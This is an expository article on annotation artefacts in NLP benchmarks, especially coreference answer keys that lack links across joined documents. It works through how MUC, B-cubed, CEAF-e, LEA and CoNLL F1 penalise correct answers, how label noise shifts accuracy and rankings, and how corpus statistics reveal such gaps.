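# Annotation artefacts in benchmarks, and how they mark correct answers wrong

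## How an answer key can mark a correct answer wrong

An annotation artefact is a feature of a benchmark's answer key that comes from how people built the dataset rather than from the task, and that changes models' scores. Some artefacts cause correct answers to be marked wrong. In the main example, from language research, benchmark builders join several documents into one long text, but the answer key does not link mentions of the same person across documents, so a model that links them loses points.

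Benchmark scores now also matter outside research. Several provisions of the EU's AI Act give benchmarks a role, including the one on classifying general-purpose models with systemic risks, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks.

### Benchmarks, answer keys and scorers

Eriksson and colleagues define a benchmark as a set of test data together with a measure of performance, which a research community adopts as a shared way to compare models. Each item in the test data pairs an input with the desired output. The desired outputs form the answer key, also called gold data, reference answers or ground truth. The scorer is the program that compares a model's outputs with the key and calculates a score.

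GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, has a key of short answers, and the scorer checks whether the model's answer is identical to the one in the key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% use exact matching of this kind at least in part and 40.7% use nothing else. With exact matching, an answer that differs from the key is marked wrong and nobody reviews it.

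Many tasks ask for a list instead of a single answer, such as every company in an article or every pair of phrases that refer to the same person. Suppose the key lists 10 items and a model returns 8, of which 6 are in the key. The 2 extra items are false positives, and the 4 that the model missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of the model's items that appear in the key, 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the key's items that the model found, 6 out of 10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67.

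### Two reports about one minister

Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same person, thing or event. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík et al., 2026), a report on a yearly contest for coreference systems, illustrates it with two sentences. The first is "Beethoven was a revolutionary artist", and the second refers to him as "the German composer" and then as "he". "Beethoven", "the German composer" and "he" are each a mention, and together they form a coreference chain. A coreference system receives the plain text and has to find the mentions and group them into chains.

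In an invented example, Monday's news report reads, "Finance minister Clara Voss presented the budget. She promised lower taxes." Thursday's reads, "Voss arrived in Vienna last night. The minister will meet her Austrian counterpart today." An annotator, a person who marks up texts for a dataset, links "Finance minister Clara Voss" with "She" in Monday's report. A colleague links "Voss", "The minister" and "her" in Thursday's. Both annotate their reports correctly. Then someone who needs longer test texts puts Thursday's report after Monday's and keeps the two sets of annotations unchanged.

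The joined text mentions one woman five times, but the key splits the mentions into two chains, as if there were two women. Five mentions make ten pairs, and the key contains only the one pair from Monday and the three from Thursday. It lacks the six pairs that link a Monday mention to a Thursday mention.

The key omits links between documents because the field treats finding them as a separate task with its own corpora. *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* (2026) defines this task, cross-document coreference resolution, as linking expressions for the same entities or events across several documents. Annotators of ordinary coreference mark links only within one document, so joining documents changes the task without updating the key.

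### Why a gap counts as an error

*TAB-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to produce structured output, describes a typical procedure for scoring coreference links. The scorer pairs each link that the model predicted with at most one link in the key. A predicted link is correct only if both of its mentions match those of the key's link and the sentence numbers agree. Every predicted link without a partner is a false positive, even a correct one between mentions that the annotators never considered. Counting everything absent from the key as wrong is called closed-world scoring.

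Annotators record the relations that hold, and closed-world scoring treats every other pair of mentions as unrelated. This is practical because a text with 100 mentions has 4,950 pairs, and no project could pay people to write "unrelated" beside nearly all of them. But a pair can be absent either because an annotator compared the mentions and found no relation or because nobody compared them, and the scorer counts the pair as unrelated in both cases.

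In the earlier count, suppose the model's 2 surplus items are links across a join, that both are true, and that the key is missing no other links. A complete key would then have 12 links, the model would have found 8 of them with no false ones, and its F1 would be 0.80 instead of 0.67. A second model that returns only the 6 links inside the documents would have perfect precision, recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75 on the faulty key, so it would rank above the model that found more. On the complete key, its F1 would be 0.67 and it would rank below.

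The annotation scope determines which pairs the annotators considered. It covers the categories that their instructions told them to mark and the stretch of text within which they had to mark them. Limits on the stretch of text are common because long texts are hard to annotate. *LongtoNotes* (Shridhar, Monath and colleagues, 2022) describes how long documents in OntoNotes, a widely used coreference corpus, were split into parts that annotators treated as independent documents. The split doesn't lower precision as long as the scorer also takes each part separately. But if someone puts the parts back together without adding the missing links between them, the scorer marks those links wrong when a system correctly finds them.

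An answer key that covers only some categories can mark correct answers wrong in any text. Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026), in *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, compared two French corpora with similar kinds of text. Annotators marked all referring expressions in Democrat, which gives 27.9 mentions per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), but only certain types of entity in the French LitBank, which gives 13.6. Their small language model, trained on all 27 of the contest's corpora together, marked 28% fewer mentions than the Democrat key contains and 64% more than the LitBank key. The model therefore marked mentions at a similar rate in both corpora, roughly 20 and 22 per 100 tokens, but was judged to have marked too few in Democrat and too many in LitBank. The 64% does not separate true mentions of unannotated types from mistakes, but a good part of the surplus is probably real, since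 Democrat's annotators marked about twice as many mentions in similar text.

### Kinds of artefact

Other errors fall within the scope of the annotation. *Event Coreference Resolution via a Multi-loss Neural Network without Using Argument Information* (2020) gives an example from ECB+, a corpus with annotated events. In one sentence, a ship "sized" (seized) 14 rifles, but the verb is not marked as an event, so a system that marks it gets a false positive. A key can also contain false entries. According to *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2025), the report on the previous round of the contest, a Korean corpus with crowdsourced annotations seems to merge distinct entities into one chain, and the organisers left these errors in place when they converted it.

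In programming benchmarks, the answer key is usually a set of tests that run against the model's code. When OpenAI introduced a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench in August 2024, it warned that the original's tests were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. A task description can also disagree with its own tests. In one example from a later audit of the related SWE-Bench Pro, the description called for a single space and the hidden test expected something else, according to the news site The Decoder.

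Software can also damage a sound key. CorefLat, a corpus of Latin literature from Plautus to Augustine, records some coreference as links between mentions and some as whole clusters. After their contest, Novák and colleagues found that the program that converted the corpus into the common format had handled only the links. Their baseline system had scored 6.8 out of 100 (CoNLL F1) on the CorefLat texts, against an average of 54.5 over all the corpora. After they repaired the converter, it scored 37 in a preliminary run. Because the baseline trains on the same corpus, the gain probably reflects both a better key and better training data. The best system in the contest had scored 62.6 on the damaged files, presumably because it had learned which links to leave out from training texts with the same gaps.

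| Kind of artefact | Example | Correct answer that loses points |
|---|---|---|
| Missing links across joins | Two joined reports on one minister, each with its own chain | Linking "Voss" to "Finance minister Clara Voss" |
| Limited annotation window | The PROIEL corpora of ancient languages, with a window of 13 sentences (Novák and colleagues) | Linking a name to a mention 40 sentences earlier |
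| Unannotated categories | The English LitBank, with six types such as people, locations and vehicles | Linking two mentions of the same ring |
| Missing items | An event verb without a mark in ECB+ | Marking the verb as an event |
| Wrong reference answers | Distinct entities in one chain in a Korean corpus | Keeping the entities apart |
| Tests stricter than the task | Overly specific tests in SWE-bench | Code that solves the problem in another way |
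| Errors in file conversion | Clusters lost from CorefLat | Linking mentions that the original corpus links |

### Cues, noise and disagreement

The phrase "annotation artefact" has an older and better-known sense that is almost the opposite, in which artefacts help a model pick the right label without doing the task. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied datasets in which crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that must be true given the original, one that might be true and one that cannot be. The workers tended to use negation in the sentence that could not be true, and to add a purpose ("to catch a stick") to the one that might be. A simple classifier that saw only the new sentence picked the right label for 67% of the examples in SNLI, the best known of these datasets, where always choosing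 the most frequent label gets 34%. One of the stronger models of the time scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test but 72.7% on the examples that this classifier got wrong.

Artefacts in the older sense inflate scores, even when every label is right. Gururangan and colleagues note that the cues do not make any particular example incorrect, and that the problem lies in how the examples are distributed. A missing link across a join is an error in the answer key, and only models that get the relation right lose points for it. Both faults come from how the dataset's makers set up the annotators' work.

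Unlike artefacts, random label noise comes from the occasional mistakes that annotators make even with good instructions. If these mistakes fall on all kinds of items, they lower most models' scores by about the same amount, and their effect on a comparison between two models shrinks as the test grows. An artefact recurs in the same place. If every joined text lacks its links across the join, adding more such texts only adds more gaps, which always lower the scores of the models that make those links. One unmarked verb in ECB+ could be a mistake or part of a pattern, and we can only tell which by examining many omissions together.

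Readers also disagree for good reasons. *The Elephant in the Coreference Room* (2025), a study of coreference in whole French novels, had 5,000 tokens from each of three books annotated twice, and the two annotations agreed at 86.4 on the CoNLL scale. Part of the disagreement came from ambiguous cases, such as plural entities, that have more than one valid interpretation. A model that chooses a different valid interpretation from the key loses points, and correcting the key would not help, because no single key is right. Links between the parts of a split document are mostly clearer. When Shridhar and colleagues had annotators decide which chains continue from one part of a document to the next, pairs of annotators made the same decision 90% of the time. Links between separate reports by different writers may be more ambiguous.

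When datasets follow different annotation rules, it is harder to say whether the model or the answer key is wrong. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (Porada, Olteanu and colleagues, 2023) shows that datasets define coreference differently. In a passage about melting permafrost, the annotators of PreCo, a corpus of English comprehension exams, linked two general mentions of "trees". The rules of OntoNotes mostly exclude links between two generic nouns, and a leading model trained on OntoNotes did not link the two mentions. It therefore lost credit on PreCo, and a model that linked such mentions would lose points on OntoNotes.

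Whether either loss is an artefact depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues discuss this as construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it stands for. The OntoNotes key is right to leave out the link between the two mentions of "trees" if the claim is only that a model follows the OntoNotes rules. But if the claim is that the model can tell when two phrases refer to the same thing, the model loses points for a defensible answer.

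## What a missing link costs: the calculation

How many points a model loses for a correct link missing from the answer key depends on the scoring formula, how many documents the benchmark's builders joined, and what else the text contains. Given all three, we can calculate the exact loss without a model or a corpus.

### Four measures of coreference

Coreference measures compare the chains of mentions in the key with the chains that the model returned. In the formulas below, K is a chain in the key, R is a chain from the model, |K| is the number of mentions in K, and |K ∩ R| is the number of mentions that the two chains share. Each formula gives recall. Swapping the key and the model's output gives precision, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Moosavi and Strube (2016) describe all four measures and their known flaws in *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?*

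The oldest measure is MUC, which Vilain, Burger and colleagues devised for the sixth Message Understanding Conference and described in *A Model-Theoretic Coreference Scoring Scheme*. It counts only the minimum number of links needed to connect a chain's mentions, so a chain of four mentions needs three links, whichever pairs they connect. For each chain in the key, the scorer counts the parts into which the model's chains divide it. Each mention the model left out counts as a separate part.

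MUC recall = Σ (|K| − parts of K) / Σ (|K| − 1)

If the key has one chain of A, B, C and D and the model returns A–B and C–D, the missing link splits the chain into two parts. Recall is (4 − 2) / (4 − 1), or 0.67, because the model returned two of the three links needed.

B-cubed scores each mention separately. For recall, the scorer computes the share of the mention's chain in the key that also appears in the model's chain for that mention, then averages these shares over all mentions in the key.

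B-cubed recall = (Σ |K ∩ R|² / |K|) / Σ |K|

The first sum is over all pairs of a key chain and a model chain, and the second is over the key chains. |K ∩ R| is squared because each of the |K ∩ R| shared mentions contributes a credit of |K ∩ R| / |K|.

Bagga and Baldwin, in *Entity-Based Cross-Document Coreferencing Using the Vector Space Model*, introduced B-cubed because MUC penalizes every wrong link equally. In their example, the key has chains of five, two and five mentions. Merging the two long chains gives the same MUC precision as merging a long chain with the short one, 90%, but B-cubed precision is 58% in the first case and 76% in the second. They also tested links between documents, using 197 *New York Times* articles that mention 35 different men called John Smith. Treating all the John Smiths as one man gave a precision of 83% on MUC and 23% on B-cubed. The heavy penalty for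 merging makes sense in that task because merging is usually wrong, but in a joined text whose key lacks links, the same penalty falls on correct merges.

Luo (2005) proposed CEAF-e, which matches whole chains one to one, in *A Performance Metric for Coreference Resolution*. The similarity of two chains K and R is 2|K ∩ R| / (|K| + |R|), which is 1 for identical chains and 0 for chains with nothing in common. The scorer finds the matching with the highest total similarity.

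CEAF-e recall = total similarity / number of chains in the key

To compute precision, the scorer divides by the number of chains the model produced. A chain that isn't paired with a reference chain scores zero, and a chain of two mentions counts as much as a chain of two hundred.

*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes MUC as link-based, B-cubed as mention-based and CEAF-e as entity-based. CoNLL F1 is the mean of their F1 values. The organisers of the 2011 and 2012 CoNLL contests ranked systems by it, and Novák and colleagues still used it as the main score in 2026. Moosavi and Strube object that an average of three unreliable measures is not reliable either. They proposed LEA, the link-based entity-aware measure, which counts every pair of mentions in a chain. A chain K with |K| mentions has link(K) = |K|(|K| − 1) / 2 pairs.

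LEA recall = Σ (|K| × Σ link(K ∩ R) / link(K)) / Σ |K|

For each chain in the key, LEA computes the share of the chain's pairs that the model also found, then weights that share by the number of mentions in the chain.

Programs have computed these measures in different ways. Suppose the key has the chain a, b, c and the model returns a, b, d. One variant of B-cubed gave this answer perfect precision, although d is wrong, while the original definition gives 0.444. Pradhan, Luo and colleagues (2014) therefore published a reference scorer that follows the original definitions, described in *Scoring Coreference Partitions of Predicted Mentions*. It is public as *reference coreference scorers* and can be used to check the coreference scores that follow.

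### Two documents, one person

Suppose a benchmark builder joins two news reports that each mention the same person four times, but adds no links between them. The answer key then has two chains of four mentions, while a model that resolves the text correctly returns one chain of eight.

MUC recall is 1 because the model's chain keeps all of each key chain's mentions together. The key divides the model's chain into two parts, so precision is (8 − 2) / (8 − 1), or 0.857, and F1 is 0.923.

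On B-cubed, recall is again 1. Each of the eight mentions is in a predicted chain of eight, but only four of those mentions share its chain in the key, so precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.667.

On CEAF-e, the similarity between the model's chain and either key chain is 2 × 4 / (4 + 8), or 0.667. The model's chain can match only one key chain, so the other scores zero. Recall is 0.667 / 2 = 0.333, precision is 0.667 / 1 = 0.667, and F1 is 0.444.

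On LEA, the model's chain contains 28 pairs. The key has 12 of them, 6 in each document. Precision is 12 / 28 = 0.429, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.600.

| Measure | Recall | Precision | F1 of the correct model | F1 of a model that stops at the join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| B-cubed | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| CEAF-e | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 1.000 |
| CoNLL F1 | – | – | 0.678 | 1.000 |
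| LEA | 1.000 | 0.429 | 0.600 | 1.000 |

A model that never links across the join matches the key exactly and scores 1. Both models would score 1 if the two documents were scored separately.

The reports about the minister Clara Voss, with two mentions on Monday and three on Thursday, give almost the same scores. A model that links all five mentions gets 0.857 on MUC, 0.684 on B-cubed and 0.500 on CEAF-e, for a CoNLL F1 of 0.680.

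Moosavi and Strube scored the reverse case. In a text from the CoNLL 2012 data, one chain of eight mentions refers to the American administration, and they scored an answer that splits it into two chains of four. The answer got 0.923 on MUC, 0.667 on B-cubed and 0.444 on CEAF-e. These values match the ones above because exchanging the key and the model's output swaps precision and recall, which leaves F1 unchanged. With a complete key, the two models in the example would swap scores. The model that links across the join would get 1, and the model that stops there would get 0.678.

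The loss of 0.322 in CoNLL F1 is the average of losses of 0.077 on MUC, 0.333 on B-cubed and 0.556 on CEAF-e. The key lacks links between 16 pairs of mentions, four in one report times four in the other, but MUC penalises only one link, because one is enough to join two chains. MUC generally penalises merging lightly. When Moosavi and Strube linked all the key's mentions in the CoNLL 2012 test set into a single chain, this useless answer scored 0.879 on MUC, compared with 0.726 for a leading system of the time.

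The large loss on CEAF-e comes partly from the one-to-one matching. In the American administration example, an answer with only one of the two half-chains scored 0.667 on CEAF-e, more than the answer with both. Likewise, in the joined reports, the correct model would score 0.667 on CEAF-e against a key with no annotation in the second report, but 0.444 against a key with both chains and no link between them. On MUC and B-cubed, the key with no annotation in the second report would lower the model's score more, to 0.600 and 0.400. The loss on CEAF-e alone is therefore a poor guide to how much of the key is missing.

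### More documents and other people

With n documents that each mention the person k times, the key has n chains of k mentions and the correct model returns one chain of nk. The same steps give:

MUC F1 = 2n(k − 1) / (2nk − n − 1)

B-cubed F1 = 2 / (n + 1)

CEAF-e F1 = 4 / (n + 1)²

LEA F1 = 2(k − 1) / (nk + k − 2)

For k = 4, the scores of the correct model fall as follows.

| Documents joined | MUC | B-cubed | CEAF-e | CoNLL F1 | LEA |
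|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.923 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.678 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.550 | 0.429 |
| 5 | 0.882 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.442 | 0.273 |
| 10 | 0.870 | 0.182 | 0.033 | 0.361 | 0.143 |

The number of mentions per document has little effect on the CoNLL F1. B-cubed and CEAF-e do not depend on it, and MUC rises towards 1 as the chains grow. For two documents, the CoNLL F1 is 0.637 with two mentions in each and approaches 0.704 with very long chains. The number of documents matters much more, so a builder who joins many short texts lowers the correct model's score more than one who joins two long ones.

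These are the worst cases, in which the text mentions nobody else. Real texts contain many people and things that appear in only one of the documents, and their chains make the loss in score smaller. Suppose that each of the two reports also has two other chains of three mentions, which the model gets right. The key now has six chains and 20 mentions, and the model returns five chains. MUC F1 is 0.966, B-cubed is 0.889 and CEAF-e is 0.848. The CoNLL F1 rises from 0.678 to 0.901, even though the key still lacks the same 16 pairs.

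If a share s of the model's mentions belongs to people who appear equally often in all n documents, B-cubed precision is 1 − s(1 − 1/n). In the diluted example, s is 8/20 and n is 2, so precision is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The size of the artefact in a real benchmark thus depends largely on how often the joined documents share people and things. Precision would fall far more for reports on one news event than for random articles.

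Even a diluted loss can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model stops at the join and also misses one entire three-mention chain. On the faulty key, its CoNLL F1 is 0.917, higher than the 0.901 for the first model, which made no mistakes. On a complete key, the first model would get 1 and the second 0.803.

In corpora that annotate singletons, predicting them correctly also reduces the effect of a missing link on the score. *Realistic Evaluation Principles for Cross-document Coreference Resolution* (2021) explains that correctly predicted singletons raise B-cubed, CEAF and LEA but not MUC, which counts only links. If the two original reports also mention ten people once each, and the model returns them as singletons, its CoNLL F1 is 0.909. OntoNotes does not annotate singletons and the 2026 contest excludes them from its main score, so they do not reduce the loss in either.

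### Keys with missing items

The same reasoning applies to any task that asks for a list of items. Suppose that the key omits a share m of the true items. A perfect model returns all of them, and the scorer counts the omitted ones as false positives. Recall is 1, precision is 1 − m, and

F1 = 2(1 − m) / (2 − m)

A perfect model gets an F1 of 0.95 if a tenth of the items is missing, 0.82 if three tenths are missing and 0.67 if half are missing. *Annotating and normalizing biomedical NEs with limited knowledge* (2019), a study of names of substances and proteins in medical texts, concluded from a review of its own system's false positives that inconsistent and incomplete annotation put the upper bound for any system far below an F1 of 1. With an estimate of m, the formula can be used to calculate that bound.

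The bound applies to models whose omissions are unrelated to the gaps in the key. A model that learned the gaps from its training data, as the best system on the CorefLat texts presumably did, can score up to 1. If a model scores above the bound, its omissions must partly coincide with the gaps in the key.

Random gaps in the key can also change which model scores higher, because they lower precision but not recall. If model A has a true precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.60, its F1 is 0.72. Model B, with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.80, has an F1 of 0.75. If the key omits 30% of the true items at random, A's precision falls to 0.63 and B's to 0.49, while recall stays the same. A's F1 is then 0.615 and B's is 0.608. The order flips once about 24% of the items are missing. F1 is pulled toward the lower of precision and recall, so a model that returns many items, some of them wrong,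 loses more F1 from gaps than a cautious model does.

### Wrong reference answers

Many benchmarks ask for a single answer to each question, and the key can be wrong instead of incomplete. Suppose that a share e of the reference answers is wrong, and that these errors are independent of how hard the questions are. A model that would answer a share a of all questions correctly gets credit for a(1 − e) of them. It can also earn undeserved credit, when its wrong answer happens to match the wrong reference answer. If c is the chance of such a match, then

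measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)ec

The measured gap between two models is the true gap times 1 − e(1 + c), where e is the share of questions with a wrong reference answer and c is the chance that a model's wrong answer matches a wrong reference. For open questions, c is close to 0, so the factor is about 1 − e. With e = 0.1, two models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score about 81% and 72%. For multiple-choice questions with four options, c is 1/3 if wrong answers spread evenly, and the factor at the same e is 0.87. For yes-or-no questions, c is 1 because every wrong answer matches a wrong reference, and the factor is 0.8.

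As long as the factor is positive, the better model stays ahead on average, but the conditions for this are strict. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that label errors leave the comparison between any two classifiers intact if every item has the same chance of an error, every wrong label is equally likely and the error rate is below (C − 1)/C, where C is the number of possible labels (75% with four options). It also proves that if the errors follow any other pattern, the comparison fails for some data and some pair of classifiers. The proof does not show how common such failures are among the models that people actually compare.

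*SALUS* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which models turn questions into database queries, estimates an error rate of 37% in the answer key for the development set of BIRD, a leading benchmark of this kind. If those errors were independent of difficulty, a true gap of 5 points between two models would shrink to about 3.2.

A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from random variation, and here it matters whether the errors affect the models together or separately. *SALUS* analyses the BIRD ranking by assuming that corrections affect each system independently. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on how the running time and memory use of programs grow, takes the opposite position for its prediction task, because each label belongs to a problem and its solution, so a wrong label is wrong for every model.

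Suppose that one model solves 600 of 1,000 items, another solves 550, and both solve 450 of the same items. If 15% of the labels are wrong at random, the expected gap falls from 50 items to 42.5. An error on an item that both models solve lowers both scores equally and doesn't change the gap, so only errors on the 250 items that just one model solves can change it. The standard deviation of the gap is the square root of 250 × 0.15 × 0.85, or 5.6 items. If each model had its own set of bad labels, errors on all 1,150 correct answers could change the gap, and the standard deviation would be 12.1 items.

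*BigO(Bench)* reports a similar ratio. With 15% of the labels corrupted, treating the errors as separate for each model overstated the standard deviation of the gap by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. Comparing a 15% error rate with a gap of a few points therefore makes a ranking look less secure than it is. This holds only for random errors. A wrong label applies to every model, but it can lower the score of just one if only that model had the right answer.

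Random errors also make each test item less informative. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) derived how many test items with unreliable labels are worth one item with a perfect label. Errors in the key also matter more as models improve. If a model has a true error rate of 2% and 5% of the reference answers are wrong, the scorer marks 6.9% of the model's answers wrong, and 4.9 of those 6.9 points are correct answers. Key errors became a problem early in spam filtering, where Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, found that labels from user feedback or outside adjudicators had higher error rates than the best filters they were meant to test.

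### Errors that fall on hard items

A better model can score lower than a worse one when the wrong reference answers are concentrated on items that only the better model can solve. Suppose a test has 100 items, 10 of which have wrong reference answers. Model S solves 85 of the 90 items with correct references and all 10 of the others. Model W solves 87 of the 90 and none of the 10. If neither model gives an answer that matches a wrong reference, S scores 85 points and W scores 87, even though S solved 95 items and W solved 87.

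The example is extreme. In a weaker version, S is the better model only if W solves at most 7 of the 10 faulty items, although W solves 97% of the sound ones. If the faulty items were like the rest, W would solve nine or ten of them and its lead would be justified. A reversal therefore requires a small difference on the sound items and faulty items that are distinctly harder for the model that scores higher. Missing links across a join meet the second condition by construction, since only a model that can make those links loses points.

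Whatever the pattern of errors, a model's measured accuracy can differ from its true accuracy only on the faulty items, so the two are within e of each other. The measured gap between two models can be off by at most e if no wrong answer matches a wrong reference, and by at most 2e otherwise. In the example, W measures 2 points ahead but is actually 8 points behind. This shift of 10 points is the largest possible for e = 0.1 without matches. If W had given the same wrong answers as the key on all ten faulty items, it would have scored 97 and the shift would have been 20 points. Lam and Stork also derived upper and lower bounds for the true error rate when the labels and the classifier are not independent.

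A lead of more than 2e is therefore safe. For BIRD, with an estimated e of 0.37, that would be a lead of 74 points, so the bound is no use there. The calculation gives the direction and limits of the loss, but not how often benchmarks come close to those limits. That depends on how many entities the joined documents share, how many items the key omits and where its errors fall. People have to examine real keys to find these out. Simulations with artificial errors can then estimate how often rankings change.

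One common reason label errors gather on hard items is that some benchmark builders make a harder test by keeping only the items that existing models fail. Suppose 5% of the labels in a set of 1,000 items are wrong, and a model solves 90% of the 950 correctly labelled items. It fails the other 95, and the scorer also marks it wrong on nearly all of the 50 mislabelled ones. If a new test were made from these failures, about 50 of its 145 labels, or a third, would be wrong. With a better model, the share would be higher.

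Image classification data fit this pattern. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimated error rates for several benchmarks derived from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, from images to which two quite different models gave the same label. The estimated rates were 1.7 to 5.8 times higher than in ImageNet itself. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which studied benchmarks built from items that models fail, found that wrong labels lower measured accuracy and may affect strong models most. In a sample of 598 images, the best model gained 10.5 points when the scorer also accepted the class that two judges agreed on.

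The correction changed the scores by many points but the rankings much less. On a sample from ImageNet-Hard, one of these benchmarks, Kendall's τ between the rankings before and after correction was 0.90. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders, and 0.90 means that about one pair of models in twenty changed places. Most comparisons between models therefore stayed the same, even though the benchmark's construction favours errors on hard items.

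## Inspecting coreference corpora for splits, joins and partial annotation

The calculation does not show how much real answer keys omit. Corpus makers describe some of their decisions about where to cut texts and which mentions to mark, and other decisions show up in simple counts of documents, mentions and chains.

### How annotators cope with long texts

Annotators of coreference usually read a text from beginning to end and decide whether each new mention refers to something already mentioned. Novák and colleagues explain that this gets harder and more expensive as the text grows, because annotators have to keep track of more entities. They counted the entities with two or more mentions in CorefUD 1.4, the collection of 29 corpora used in the 2026 contest. An average document has 254 in OpenBoek, a corpus of long passages from Dutch novels, and 29 in PDTSC, a corpus of spoken Czech.

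Corpus makers have saved work by cutting texts into short documents, limiting how far back annotators have to look, annotating only part of each document or restricting the types of entity annotated. These shortcuts affect scores in different ways.

PDTSC consists of transcribed conversations, including testimonies of Shoah survivors and dialogues with a companion chatbot for lonely people. For technical reasons, its makers cut the conversations into documents of 50 sentences, and annotators linked mentions only within each document. This does no harm as long as the pieces are not rejoined. The same is true of the split documents in OntoNotes, to which LongtoNotes later added the missing links.

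Reassembling a conversation causes a scoring problem, because the key has a separate narrator chain for each piece. One person does most of the talking in these dialogues, so the narrator of a testimony probably refers to himself or herself in nearly every piece. If ten pieces each mention the narrator 20 times and there are no other entities, the formulas above give a system that correctly links them all a CoNLL F1 of about 0.40. Other entities would reduce the loss, but less than in a news report, because the narrator accounts for a large share of the mentions.

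LitBank's texts are cut differently. Its 100 documents are excerpts of about 2,000 tokens from English fiction, and the rest of each book is not in the corpus. The cut creates no missing links because there are no further parts to join. However, no chain can be longer than the excerpt, so a LitBank score is limited evidence of performance on whole novels. The LitBank key lacks some links because its annotation is restricted to six types of entity.

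### The range of chains as a warning sign

The two PROIEL corpora, of Ancient Greek and Old Church Slavonic, have long documents, but their annotators looked back no more than 13 sentences. Sentences in the Greek corpus average about 10 words, so the window covers some 130 words, in documents that average 3,374. A chain can presumably extend beyond the window if its mentions follow each other closely, which would explain how one Greek chain has 332 mentions. But if a person goes unmentioned for 20 sentences and then reappears, the key probably has two chains, and a system that links the later mentions to the earlier ones loses points.

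This kind of limit can be seen in the range of the chains. Novák and colleagues define the range of an entity as the number of words between its first and last mention. Leaving out singletons, they report the 95th percentile for each corpus, which is the range that 95% of chains stay within. Dividing this figure by the average document length makes the corpora comparable. The ratio can exceed 1 because the longest chains are in documents that are longer than average.

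| Corpus | Words per document | 95th-percentile range in words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin CorefLat | 1,623 | 82 | 0.05 |
| Ancient Greek PROIEL | 3,374 | 290 | 0.09 |
| Old Church Slavonic PROIEL | 2,375 | 279 | 0.12 |
| Turkish ITCC | 2,307 | 1,032 | 0.45 |
| Dutch OpenBoek | 11,502 | 8,708 | 0.76 |
| Czech PDTSC | 479 | 400 | 0.83 |
| English LitBank | 2,105 | 1,939 | 0.92 |
| French LitBank | 9,551 | 11,583 | 1.21 |

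The other 21 corpora in the collection have ratios above 0.85. The three lowest belong to the two corpora with a 13-sentence window and to CorefLat, the Latin corpus that lost links in conversion. The Turkish corpus would be the next one to check.

The ratio can be low even when no links are missing. A collection of letters or short episodes, each with its own cast, would have short chains in a long document even if the key were complete. The ratio also does not detect every limit. PDTSC has a normal ratio because cutting the conversations shortened the documents along with the chains. The cuts show in the uniform length of the documents, which average 47.5 sentences against a maximum of 50.

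The short chains in CorefLat were a sign of the conversion fault that the organisers found only after the contest. The corpus contains one book each by Caesar and Augustine and two plays, Plautus's *Curculio* and Seneca's *Medea*. Its average chain has 2.8 mentions and its longest has 14, although the title character of a play would normally have far more. Chains this short are consistent with a converter that dropped whole clusters of mentions.

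Even on the repaired data, the baseline scored well below its average across all the corpora. The remaining gap may not be an artefact, since the texts span about six centuries and include both prose and drama, and the training set is small.

### What the OntoNotes rules leave out

Even within one part of an OntoNotes document, the answer key deliberately omits many links. The corpus's makers wanted annotators to agree at least 90% of the time, so they left out the kinds of coreference on which people tend to disagree. Zeldes (2021), a self-described admirer of the corpus, lists what they left out in his critique, *Opinion Piece*.

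The English guidelines treat every noun phrase that begins with "a" or "an", and every noun without an article, as generic and forbid links between two generic phrases. A *Wall Street Journal* article in the corpus mentions "program trading" twice in the same sense, but the key does not link the two mentions. A pronoun may link to a generic phrase, but only to one. If the key linked a later "it" to the second mention, a system that linked all three would lose points for including the first.

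Other rules depend on the form of the phrase. In "stock market volatility", "stock market" modifies another noun, so the key does not link it to "the market" later in the text, although it would link a name such as "Hong Kong" in the same position. The key also does not link the year in "the 1999 handover" to the year in "December 19, 1999", because annotators could only mark a full date as a whole.

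The annotators did not always follow these rules. Zeldes found a passage in which they linked "2005", inside a date, to "the same year". The Chinese guidelines give the word for "society" as an example of a generic noun, but the Chinese key contains 44 linked instances of it. In the Arabic part, annotators linked kinds of modifiers that the English rules exclude. Reading the guidelines is therefore not enough to know what a key contains, and a system may lose points in English for a kind of link that would earn credit in Arabic.

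In defence of the rules, one of the paper's reviewers pointed out that criteria based on grammatical articles can raise agreement between annotators, which for some purposes matters more than coverage. An answer key with more links but less agreement would replace some missing links with disputed ones. The examples also don't show how often systems lose points because of the exclusions. Measuring that would require annotating the excluded links and scoring systems again.

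### Partial annotation across documents

Corpora for linking events and entities across documents can have annotations on only a small fraction of their text. *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* describes uCDCR, which brings 12 such English corpora into one format. The best known, ECB+, has 976 news articles. Its annotators typically worked on only the first sentences of an article, and they marked people, places and dates only when these took part in an event.

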